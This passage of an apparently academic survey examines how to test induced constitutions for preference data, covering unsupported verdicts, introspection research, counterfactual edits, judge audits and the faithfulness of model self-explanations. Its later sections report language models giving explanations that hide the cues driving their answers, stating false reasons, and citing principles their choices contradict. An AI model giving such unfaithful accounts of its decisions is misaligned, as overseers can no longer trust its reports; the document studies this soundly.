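With 31 principles, the minimum is 2^15 (32,768) leaves. The constitutions in the experiment had 30 principles and came from at most 800 training pairs, so nearly all the leaves of such a tree would have had no data. A priority vote over 31 principles needs only 63 leaves, two for each principle and one for the case where none applies. A small tree therefore tends to learn a priority order. With refined principles, the tree and the priority vote gave the same verdict on 95.5% of pairs.

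The lemma applies to a tree that must be right for every possible pattern of votes. Real votes are often missing or correlated, and a much smaller tree might match the majority on most patterns that occur, so the lemma is only a possible explanation for the tree's poor score. It does show that a small tree can fail to imitate a judge that is simply counting votes, so a tester shouldn't conclude from such a failure that the judge uses a complicated rule. Boosted trees can approximate counting because they add up many small contributions, and their accuracy was close to that of the majority vote.

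### Verdicts that the list does not support

Comparing executors shows that a list leaves some verdicts open, but not which ones. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a test for individual pairs. Let *x_k* be positive if response A is better on criterion *k*, negative if B is better, and zero if they are equal. Let *W* be the set of weightings that the written criteria permit, with the weights in each adding up to 1. The criteria support a verdict for A only if

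$$\min_{w\in W}\ \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

and a verdict for B only if the maximum of the same sum is below zero. In other words, every permitted weighting has to favour the same response.

In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Response A names two travel options and mentions the cost. Response B recommends one option and stays within 12 words. Each of the four criteria rewards one of these features, so the differences between A's and B's scores are (+1, +1, −1, −1). If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the sum is 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = +0.40, and A wins. If the weights are swapped, the sum is −0.40, and B wins. The criteria permit both weightings, so they don't determine which response is better.

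When a constitution gives no weights and every principle counts for something, it supports a verdict only if at least one principle favours the winner and none opposes it. Economists call this Pareto dominance. In the ten-pair example, seven pairs pass this test. The other three, pairs 5, 7 and 8, are the ones on which the two priority orders disagreed. A supported verdict can still be wrong, as in pair 9, where P1 is the only principle that favours either response and it favours the wrong one.

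Pan and colleagues use "silent value completion" to describe a judge naming a winner without stating the trade-off that the verdict requires. The term describes only the judge's output, since the unstated trade-off may or may not have played a part in its internal reasoning.

The TradeoffBench benchmark measures how often this happens, using simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Its five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In the main test, the judges received the exact result for each criterion, so they didn't have to assess any text. Their instructions were to answer "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted, and explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

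Six open-weight models without reasoning gave the right answer on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. Pan and colleagues then swapped the two responses and repeated the test. Only 577 of the 2,233 unsupported choices stayed with the same response after the swap, and all 577 followed the banned majority rule. GLM-4-9B named whichever response came first in both orders on 766 pairs. Much of the failure was therefore position bias rather than a consistent preference among criteria.

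Reasoning almost eliminated the violations when Pan and colleagues gave three models every possible pattern of results on five criteria, in both orders and three formats. The models named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments with reasoning enabled, compared with 2,075 (21%) with it disabled. Reasoning helps a judge follow a rule for handling conflicts, but the criteria still have to include that rule.

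GPT-6.1-sol read the actual responses for 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. It never named a winner when the prompt stated the rule, but it named one in 176 of 400 cases when the prompt left trade-offs unspecified. It correctly reported that the criteria conflicted in all 176. In 119 of them (29.8% of all 400), it stated no trade-off, although the prompt allowed an explanation. When it named a winner and the criteria were unevenly split, it always chose the response that more criteria favoured. It named a winner in 96% of cases when the criteria split four to one, compared with 5% when they split one to one.

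These tasks are artificial, and models may leave the trade-off unstated less often in ordinary conversations. On a small set of real responses from MultiPref, a dataset in which people compare AI answers, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 36 of the 37 cases where it reported a conflict, and left the trade-off unstated in only six of them.

The usual test of an induced constitution doesn't let the judge abstain, so when the principles favor different responses in a pair, the judge has to decide using a premise that the constitution doesn't contain.

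### When the criterion scores come from someone else

Even a fully explicit rule can give the wrong answer if its inputs don't reflect the views of the person whose choice it is meant to explain. Pan and colleagues showed this without using a language model. In MultiPref, four people judge every pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gives an overall preference. They applied Pareto dominance first to each person's own three judgments, then to the average of the other three people's judgments, keeping that person's overall preference as the target.

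The rule produced a winner with both sets of inputs for 2,707 preferences. It contradicted the person's overall preference in 0.6% of these cases with their own judgments and in 28.8% with the substitutes. Substituting a single other person's judgments gave a similar gap (29.9% compared with 0.6%, on a slightly smaller set), so averaging was not the cause.

An annotator model's votes are also not the judgments of the people whose preferences are being explained, so a constitution could name the right criteria, combine them correctly and still fail. The 0.6% figure reflects close agreement between people's criterion judgments and their overall preferences, but it doesn't prove that the criteria produced those preferences. People gave both for the same pair, and someone who already liked a response may have marked it higher on every criterion.

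The same data suggest that conflicts can be fairly rare with only a few broad criteria. In 93% of the 3,515 cases where a person preferred one response overall, one response was Pareto dominant on that person's own judgments, meaning it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A list of 30 principles gives many more opportunities for conflict, so this figure probably doesn't carry over to a typical induced constitution.

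### Making the rule explicit

The most direct remedy is to write the priorities or weights into the constitution. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) uses a constitution whose 26 clauses cover ten values and include rules about which value comes first in a conflict. A strict ranking of the ten values would settle conflicts between all 45 pairs, but it is often too crude, since a trivial gain in a higher value would outweigh any loss in a lower one.

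Weights allow compromises, but they have to be set somehow. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes several existing approaches, each with a drawback. Experts can set the weights, but this is expensive. Language models can compare the importance of criteria, but their comparisons may be inconsistent. Another method reduces the weight of criteria that overlap, but ignores how important they are. For an induced constitution, the tester can also fit weights to the training labels. These weights should then be part of the published constitution and go through the same held-out tests as the principles.

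A range of weights can be enough to decide a comparison. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare responses on four criteria and choose an overall winner. They allowed each criterion a weight between 20% and 40%. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, A wins by at least 60% to 40%. If two favour A, one favours B and the fourth is equal, some weights within the range produce a tie, so the pair remains undecided. Using this range increased the share of pairs with a verdict from 78.0% under Pareto dominance to 80.5%. The added verdicts contradicted people's overall choices in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the verdicts Pareto dominance had already given.

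Asking people to settle a few conflicts gave riskier results. For 80 MultiPref raters, Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices each to narrow the range of permitted weights. For two raters, no set of weights fitted all their choices. The narrower range produced 110 additional verdicts. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of these cases, and 16 of those 106 verdicts were wrong (15.1%). Testers should report the accuracy of these additional verdicts separately, because the overall score can be good even when the error rate is much higher on the conflicts the weights were meant to resolve.

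When there is no good basis for a trade-off, the executor should be able to answer "undetermined". The tester would then report the share of pairs on which the constitution supports a verdict and its accuracy on those pairs. Since the undetermined pairs already have human labels, a discoverer could look for a pattern in how people resolved the conflicts and propose a priority to test on new pairs.

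The easiest remedy is to publish the result of a transparent executor, such as a majority vote, beside the judge's, along with how often the two agree and the share of tied or empty votes. Once the annotator model has voted, a majority vote takes almost no extra compute. For DeepSeek with refined principles on AlpacaEval, the majority vote scored 75.0% and the judge 72.7%. The difference is only three of the 128 test pairs, but it gives no reason to prefer the judge, whose rule nobody can inspect. If the judge scores much higher, the tester should check the votes, the ties and the missing prompt before crediting the judge's lead to the constitution.

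## Comparing the principles with the reasons people had

A constitution can reproduce the labels, predict choices on new pairs and be interpreted the same way by every annotator model, yet name nothing that influenced the people who chose. The labels alone don't show whether its principles influenced them, so a tester can also collect their written reasons, let them correct a model's guesses about their preferences, or change one feature of a response and ask them to choose again.

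### Equal accuracy, different explanations

Clifford and colleagues ran ordinary ICAI on PRISM with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat in every role, then with GPT-4o-mini. The two LLM judges reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the test labels, a difference of one pair in 400, but the constitutions have little in common. The first ten principles from DeepSeek favour responses that show understanding of the user's concern, consider personal relationships and stay in character. Those from GPT-4o-mini favour responses that invite the user to elaborate, give advice on cash flow and suggest regular maintenance.

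Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their scores matched, so the example shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. The lists may also conflict less than they seem to, since a principle about relationships and one about cash flow apply to different conversations and could both be true. Judges with these two scores could agree with each other on anywhere from 32% to nearly 100% of the pairs. A tester could check whether the lists conflict by merging them. If the merged list does better on held-out pairs than either list alone, each probably captures something the other misses.

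The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called the general problem the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people report the same facts about an incident but tell very different stories. He illustrated it with a search for the best regression equation that uses five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error. No variable appears in all three of his example equations, and only one appears in two, so each implies a different set of important variables. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this means an analyst can't determine which model generated the data.

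Lists of principles leave even more room for this. Clifford and colleagues chose 30 principles from 100 candidates, which allows about 3 × 10²⁵ different lists. Another discoverer would also have proposed other candidates.

Breiman also found that removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. A tester can check a constitution in a similar way by dropping a few pairs, repeating the discovery and counting how often each consideration reappears. The data do not establish a consideration that appears in only some of the runs, and even appearing in every run is only mild support, because a discoverer that habitually mentions clarity will mention it every time.

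### Predicting a judge without describing the judgment

The problem remains even when one person made all the judgments and can be questioned about them. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) studied how people combine information when they assess others. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. Hoffman fitted a weighted sum of the nine items to each judge's ratings, and these sums correlated 0.948 with the first judge's ratings and 0.829 with the second's. The judges were not perfectly consistent when they rated the same people again some days later, and after a correction for this, the formula predicted the first judge's ratings almost perfectly.

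Hoffman denied that even perfect prediction would reveal the mental process. Suppose a judge's ratings fit the first of these formulas:

$$J = X + Y \qquad\qquad J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

The second formula fits equally well whenever *X* + *Y* is not negative, because the expression under the root is (*X* + *Y*)². The two formulas describe different calculations, but no set of ratings could distinguish them. Hoffman compared this to calcite and aragonite, two minerals with the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. He called a formula of this kind a "paramorphic representation", after the mineralogists' term for such pairs.

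He also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine items according to their importance. The second judge's points agreed closely with the fitted weights. The first judge's points differed from the weights on three items, although the formula predicted that judge better.

In another case, a psychologist who rated people's sociability explained that he considered some test scores in pairs and paid most attention to extreme values. Hoffman built these features into a formula, which correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman remarked that people may like to think they are more complex than they are. He may be right, but by his own argument a slightly better fit can't show that the psychologist was wrong about how he reasoned.

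An induced constitution has the same problem as Hoffman's formulas, with the added difficulty that its labels usually come from many people who weigh things differently.

### Reasons in the annotators' own words

Some datasets, including HelpSteer2, record the annotators' reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other picks out the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context. The annotator slightly preferred the second response.

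The preferred response is longer (53 words against 21) and more specific, so a discoverer could easily propose "select the more detailed response". The annotator gave a different reason, noting that the first response seemed "a little snarky" and that the request for English came across as dismissive.

The principle about detail would still predict this label correctly. When Bell and colleagues ran ICAI on HelpSteer2, the constitution included "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer". The flurk pair would count as a correct prediction in the constitution's reconstruction accuracy.

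Their own method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), starts from the written reasons.

1. A language model reads the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's justification, and rewrites the justification as one or more general principles.
2. The algorithm groups principles whose embeddings are similar enough. ICAI fixes the number of groups in advance, which can force unrelated principles together.
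3. A language model summarises the five most central principles in each group. (ICAI keeps one at random.)
4. A language model applies each summary to the preference pairs. The score is the number of correct votes divided by the number of relevant pairs plus nine.

Adding nine to the denominator penalises principles that are relevant to few pairs. A principle that is right on all three of its relevant pairs scores 3/12, or 25%, while one that is right on 60 out of 100 scores 60/109, or 55%.

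GCAI then adds general principles from the PRISM survey, in which people described how AI systems should behave. A language model splits each statement into principles, and a clustering method keeps different groups of views represented. The algorithm ranks the clusters by how closely their members agree. In the experiments, the final constitution had ten principles, five from each source.

Only the five principles drawn from written reasons could explain the HelpSteer2 choices. The general principles come from other people, who were not explaining a choice between two responses, and GCAI does not score them on preference pairs. Anyone judging whether a GCAI constitution is faithful should therefore assess the two halves separately. Even the half drawn from written reasons can leave out a genuine reason because it is rare or predicts poorly. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions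 may still explain the data equally well, but they expect theirs to be closer to the annotators' reasoning.

Annotators' written reasons can also test a constitution, provided it was induced from the labels alone. For each pair where a principle correctly predicts the annotator's choice, a reader checks whether the annotator's note mentions the consideration in that principle. The reader then repeats the check with the notes shuffled among the pairs. Vague notes such as "more helpful" match almost any principle, so only matches above the shuffled rate count as evidence.

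### Whether people know their reasons

This comparison assumes that people can say why they chose. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many psychology experiments and concluded that people often can't. In one experiment, participants wrote essays against their own opinions and moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked to explain a response report the causes they judge plausible, rather than examining a memory of what went on in their minds.

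A discoverer also proposes plausible causes. When a principle matches an annotator's note, both may reflect the same common-sense idea of what makes an answer good, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. Length is an obvious risk because few people would write that they chose a response for being longer, even if its length swayed them. The flurk note is more informative because it includes something that the easy guess left out.

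Experiments on choice blindness illustrate the objection. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants often failed to notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were no less detailed, confident or emotionally engaged than explanations of real choices.

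*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

A reason someone gives for a choice they never made can't have caused that choice, so people can evidently rationalise after the fact with ease. We can't tell from the experiments how many ordinary explanations are false. An annotator who can still see both responses can also point to a phrase, which is harder to do with the taste of jam.

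Nisbett and Wilson accept that reports are accurate when the cause is both noticeable and plausible, as a rude phrase is. They would attribute the accuracy to a correct theory about what annoys people rather than to introspection, but a tester only needs the reason to be right. Critics reanalysed one of the supporting studies, found evidence that people did have access to their mental processes, and argued that the useful question is when they do.

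Timing may be one such condition. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended reports people give while working on a task. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarised debate over introspection. Reports given afterwards seem less reliable, with a good deal of forgetting and invention. Testers should therefore ask annotators to comment as they read, before they choose. They could also switch the recorded choice on a few pairs, with the consent and debriefing that deception requires, to measure how often annotators defend a choice they didn't make.

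### Letting people correct the inferences

People may find it easier to recognise a wrong explanation than to write a correct one. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used this idea in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and one with 449 who chose between films.

A language model first listed reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, without knowing what anyone had chosen. It then condensed these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour intensity for films. Each participant made 20 choices. One group only chose. A second group also saw three inferences after each choice and could keep or remove each one. A third group could move each inference along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

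The researchers estimated each person's weights on the ten dimensions, θ, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta)\ +\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\ +\ \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

The first term favors weights that fit the choices, and the second penalizes extreme weights. In the third, $\bar{\theta}$ stands for the weights that the person's corrections imply, and μ sets how strongly the corrections count. Setting μ to zero removes the corrections from the model, which gives the baseline for the two groups that gave feedback. For the group that only made choices, the baseline uses ten random dimensions.

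| Group | Accuracy gain, dilemmas | Accuracy gain, films | Summary preference, dilemmas | Summary preference, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | +8.1 points | +6.8 points | – | – |
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Accuracy is the share of a person's choices that the model predicts correctly, counting only choices it was not fitted to. The last two columns come from a six-point scale on which participants compared two written summaries of their preferences. Positive numbers mean that participants favoured the summary that used their corrections. Participants in both feedback groups also rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate.

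All of these effects are statistically significant except the −0.7. In that case, participants who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the corrected summary, although the corrections had not improved prediction. They may have recognised their own edits. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tuned λ and μ after the experiment to calculate accuracy, while participants saw summaries made with the original settings. Still, a person's approval of an explanation is evidently a poor substitute for testing it.

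The gains on dilemmas show that the corrections contained information about people's preferences that the model had not learned from their choices. This is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading of Nisbett and Wilson. The benefit was largest after a few choices and shrank as more came in, as one would expect if the corrections gave the model information early that it would eventually have learned from the choices.

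Better prediction after editing doesn't show that a named dimension produced any particular choice. Someone who likes slow films might accept "emotional depth" because the two often go together, and the correction would still improve prediction. The corrections could also have influenced later choices, since a participant who has just confirmed a love of humour may pick the next comedy to be consistent. Collecting all the choices before asking for any corrections would rule this out. Participants also couldn't add a dimension of their own, so they couldn't supply a consideration that the language model had left out.

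Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for AI responses, including conciseness, structure and depth, but did not test them with people. These dimensions overlap much more than those for films or dilemmas. On average, the others predict 46% of the variation in each dimension, compared with 10% to 17% in the other three domains they studied. Someone who confirms a preference for depth may therefore be responding to structure, and asking them again won't show which.

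### Changing one feature and asking again

Detailed responses are usually longer, so a preference for detail and a preference for length produce many of the same labels. Hoffman considered a similar case. A judge estimates people's intelligence from their high-school rating and their father's IQ, which are correlated, but looks only at the school rating. The father's IQ will then correlate with the judgments even though the judge ignored it. In a regression with both items, its weight is

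$$\beta_F=\frac{r_F-r_S\,r_{FS}}{1-r_{FS}^2}$$

Here $r_F$ and $r_S$ are the correlations of the father's IQ and the school rating with the judgments, and $r_{FS}$ is the correlation between the IQ and the rating. If the father's IQ is related to the judgments only through the school rating, then $r_F = r_S r_{FS}$ and the weight is zero, as it should be.

Statistical control therefore works if the regression includes the feature the judge used. With AI responses, nobody can be sure of having measured every such feature. Strong correlations between features also make the weights imprecise. If length and detail are correlated at 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

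Editing a response breaks the correlation directly. The procedure has five steps.

1. The tester selects pairs on which the principle votes for the preferred response.
2. A person or a model rewrites one response so that only the named feature changes.
3. Readers who don't know the purpose check that the feature changed and look for other differences.
4. Annotators label the edited pairs, mixed with unedited ones.
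5. The tester compares how often the labels reverse in each group.

For the flurk pair, the tester could change the dismissive response to "I'm sorry, I don't recognise some of those words. Can you please tell me what they mean? I'm here to help!" This version has 21 words, like the original, but no longer complains about the user's language. The preference for the longer response should weaken if tone decided the label, and persist if detail did. The tester could also keep the snarky tone and add detail.

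Even this small rewrite has a side effect. It replaces a request to rephrase with a request for definitions, which some people may find more helpful. A language model doing the rewriting may also correct grammar, add qualifications or introduce its own style. One remedy is to have the model remove the feature, then rewrite the result to restore it, and have annotators compare the two rewritten versions. Both versions have the model's style and other incidental changes, so these largely cancel out, but changes that always accompany the feature remain.

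Some features can't vary alone. To compare a detailed response with a plainer one of the same length, the writer has to either cut something else from the detailed one or pad the plainer one, and readers may dislike padding. It helps to try both. If people prefer the detailed response in both comparisons, neither length nor padding is enough to explain the preference.

People sometimes change their minds even when nothing has been edited, so the test needs unedited pairs for comparison. If 20% of the labels on those pairs reverse on a second reading and editing raises the rate to 35%, the tester would need about 135 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Before paying for human labels, the tester could check whether the rewriting is precise enough by trying it on datasets with planted rules, where the right answer is known.

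If the original annotators are unavailable, new ones can label the edited pairs. The result describes what influences the new annotators, and applies to the original choices only to the extent that the two groups are alike.

### Considerations on which the responses never differ

Some considerations leave no trace in the labels at all. The model of choice that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, which is also standard in training on human preferences, gives the probability of choosing response A over response B as

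$$P(A)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k \theta_k\,(a_k-b_k)\Big)$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ measure how far each response has feature *k*, $\theta_k$ is the weight the person gives it, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the two responses are equal on a feature in every pair, the difference is always zero and its weight drops out of the formula. The labels would look the same whether people cared about that feature intensely or not at all.

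This happens most easily with standards that AI models already meet. A model that has learned not to insult users rarely produces a pair in which one response is insulting, so the labels contain almost no evidence that people mind insults. Bell and colleagues searched the HelpSteer2 justifications and the PRISM survey statements for keywords on several themes.

| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM statements |
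|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Different people were answering different questions, so the response pairs may not explain the whole gap. But one would expect this pattern if most pairs gave annotators little to say about safety or fairness.

The absence of a principle from an induced constitution is therefore not evidence that people don't care about it. GCAI includes survey statements because they can suggest which principles are missing, and edited responses can test whether people care about those principles. A tester could take a pair in which both responses respect the user's privacy, add a breach of privacy to the preferred one, and ask people to choose again. If they switch to the other response, privacy matters to them, which no analysis of the original labels could have shown.

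## Testing whether a model acts on the principles

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times with one detail changed, so its reasons are easier to test than a person's. The tester first has to decide which model the claim is about, because three different models might follow an induced constitution:

- The judge reads the constitution and names a winner for each pair.
- The labelling model made the original choices, in datasets where an AI system did the labelling.
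- The trained model learned from the preferences or from the constitution, and usually answers users without the list in its prompt.

Each of these models needs its own test, because a principle that guides one model's choices may only rationalise another's. Suppose a labelling model prefers longer answers, and a discoverer explains its choices with "select the more thorough response". That principle rationalises the labelling model's choices, but a judge given the principle may actually look for thoroughness. A model trained on the original labels may learn only to write longer answers.

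### Editing the constitution

To test whether the judge acts on a principle, the tester edits that principle and keeps the pairs and the rest of the prompt fixed. Suppose "select the more concise response" is the only principle that applies to a set of 100 pairs, and the judge would pick the more concise response in 60 of them without any guidance. The table shows how many times the judge would pick that response after each edit if it nearly always followed the principles, and if it ignored them.

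| Edit to the principle | Judge follows the text | Judge ignores the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 |
| Reword it with the same meaning | 90 | 60 |
| Remove it | 60 | 60 |
| Replace it with an irrelevant principle | 60 | 60 |
| Reverse it: "select the less concise response" | 10 | 60 |

Removing a principle and replacing it should have the same result, but removal also shortens the list, which could change verdicts by itself. If verdicts change after removal but not after replacement, the principle's content did not cause the change.

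Reversing a principle is the most useful edit when the judge already shares the preference it describes. Deleting the principle wouldn't show whether the judge was following it, because a judge that picks the concise response in 90 pairs without guidance will still do so after the deletion. Findeis and colleagues in effect reversed whole constitutions when they reversed the labels, but GPT-4o could have achieved much of its gain by swapping all its usual verdicts. Reversing one principle at a time guards against this, because verdicts on pairs the principle doesn't cover should stay the same.

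Removing a principle can fail to show that it matters if another principle overlaps with it. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) solve this problem for checklists where one failed check fails the whole output. If a flawed output fails three checks, removing any one of them leaves the verdict unchanged, so a removal test would give none of them credit. Their method gives each check a third of the credit. They prove that this equals the Shapley value, which is the average difference a check makes when checks are added in random order. The formula doesn't apply to principles that compete with one another, but a tester can still remove overlapping principles as a group.

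Rewording also needs care, especially if a language model does it. When Asgari and colleagues had a Claude model review a rubric for ambiguity and gaps, it added requirements that were not in the task, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. A model is likely to change more in a review than in a paraphrase, but someone should still check that the original and reworded versions mean the same thing.

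### What audits of judges have found

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested a change that should make no difference to a judge. They took rubrics with numbered scales and reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and kept the descriptions the same. They then converted the reversed scores back, which on a five-point scale means subtracting each one from 6. They also ran the original rubric twice to measure noise, and calculated

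$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

Here $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of items that got the same score in both ordinary runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share that got the same score in an ordinary run and the converted run.

Correcting for noise changes which judges look reliable. On a summarisation benchmark, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 had almost the same $A_{\text{flip}}$, at 81% and 82%. But Gemma repeated its own scores 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 86%, so reversing the scale lowered Gemma's agreement by 17 points and GPT-5.4's by 4.

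Testing seven judges on five benchmarks gave 35 configurations. The difference Δ was positive in 34 of them and zero in the other. It exceeded two points in 30, and in 25 of those the confidence interval was entirely above zero. If the numbering had no effect, about half of the non-zero differences should have been negative.

The numbers on the scale evidently influence scores, but the judges may still follow the descriptions most of the time. A scale on which 1 is best is unusual, so a judge may score some items as if higher numbers were better. These judges also scored one response at a time, whereas a judge with a constitution compares two and gives no number. The closest equivalent test for a constitution would be to reorder or paraphrase the principles and apply the same correction for noise.

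In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a judge had passed a response, using only the text of the rubric criterion. Most of the criteria came from HealthBench, for which clinicians wrote requirements for answers to medical questions. The classifiers predicted the verdicts better than chance.

A judge that reads every response carefully could also produce that result, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A classifier could learn, for example, that responses usually fail a demand for an exact drug dose. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments. In the first, they gave the judge 493 pairs of responses. Each pair had one response written to satisfy a criterion and one written to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of pairs. In the second, they kept the response and reversed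 the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama.

The second result looks worse than it is, because reversing a criterion shouldn't always reverse the verdict. If "recommends a diuretic" becomes "advises against a diuretic", a response that never mentions diuretics fails both. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was a small model, and so was the model that wrote the reversed criteria and the test responses. Bagaria and colleagues checked samples by hand but acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed responses may have contributed to the result.

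With stronger judges and more concrete criteria, Asgari and colleagues found that verdicts closely followed the wording of the criteria. Three Claude 5.5 models judged reports on security problems in invented cloud systems, where the researchers had planted every flaw. The three judges passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports when using six handwritten checks, but only 0% to 4% when using twelve checks written by Claude Opus. Nearly all the generated checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem. Rewriting the same checks as a paragraph or a set of scores changed the pass rates by only a few percentage points. Without any checks, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had missed a planted problem.

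The format mattered more on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that people had checked against source documents. Ten checks written as a checklist passed 41% of the faithful answers, while the same checks written as a paragraph passed 75%. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule for combining the checks, since one "no" on the checklist fails the whole answer.

These studies are easier to reconcile if judges follow concrete criteria more reliably than vague ones. Kim and colleagues found that, for six of the seven judges, the effect was smallest on a summary's consistency with its source, which a judge can check in the text, and largest on coherence or relevance. Induced principles such as "use engaging, explanatory language" are closer to the vague kind. None of these audits edited an induced constitution, so a tester can't assume that a judge that follows a security checklist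 will also follow an induced constitution.

### Reasons a model gives for its own choices

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns that a model's coherent reasons for a choice may be a rationale it generated rather than the source of the decision. So when a model supplied the labels, asking for its reasons may not reveal them, even though it is the easiest method. Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). When they added cues to prompts that steered models towards particular answers, the models wrote step-by-step explanations that justified those answers without mentioning the cues.

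In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested stated reasons without planting a cue. Six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters chose among candidates with short profiles. Each model then named a candidate it had ruled out and what that profile lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact to the rejected profile and asked the model to choose again. The control was an unrelated sentence of about the same length. If the stated reason mattered, the missing fact should change the choice more often than the control.

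The effect was statistically significant when three of the models chose among four candidates (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). It was not significant with the other three models, or when the original three chose among six candidates.

The strongest result came from the test with six candidates, where a sentence unrelated to the model's stated reason changed the choice more often when added to the rejected profile than to one the model had not mentioned. An edit can evidently affect a choice whatever its content, so the test of a constitution needs an irrelevant principle as a control. The model also gave false reasons in about 32% of its specific complaints, claiming that a fact was missing when it was in the profile.

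### Predicting new choices from a stated principle

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes a more general test called counterfactual simulatability. An observer reads a model's answer and explanation, predicts what the model will do with a different input, and checks the prediction. A good explanation must be general enough to apply to new inputs and precise enough for the observer to predict correctly. For example, an observer can use "Select the more concise response" to predict the choice on most new pairs, but can predict very little from "select the response that suits the user best".

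*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the output for the input being explained. Reconstructing the labels that produced a constitution is a kind of forward simulation, and it is an easier test because the discoverer wrote the principles after seeing the answers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help with new inputs.

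1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question, its answer and the new question. It predicts the new answer once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question.

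The result is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 9/30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped predict every model's answers, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Some of the shortfall arises because models answer inconsistently. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to each question would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for a predictor given the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same kind of test with both people and models as predictors,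 and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

An explanation can still be badly wrong in a particular case. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't explain both choices.

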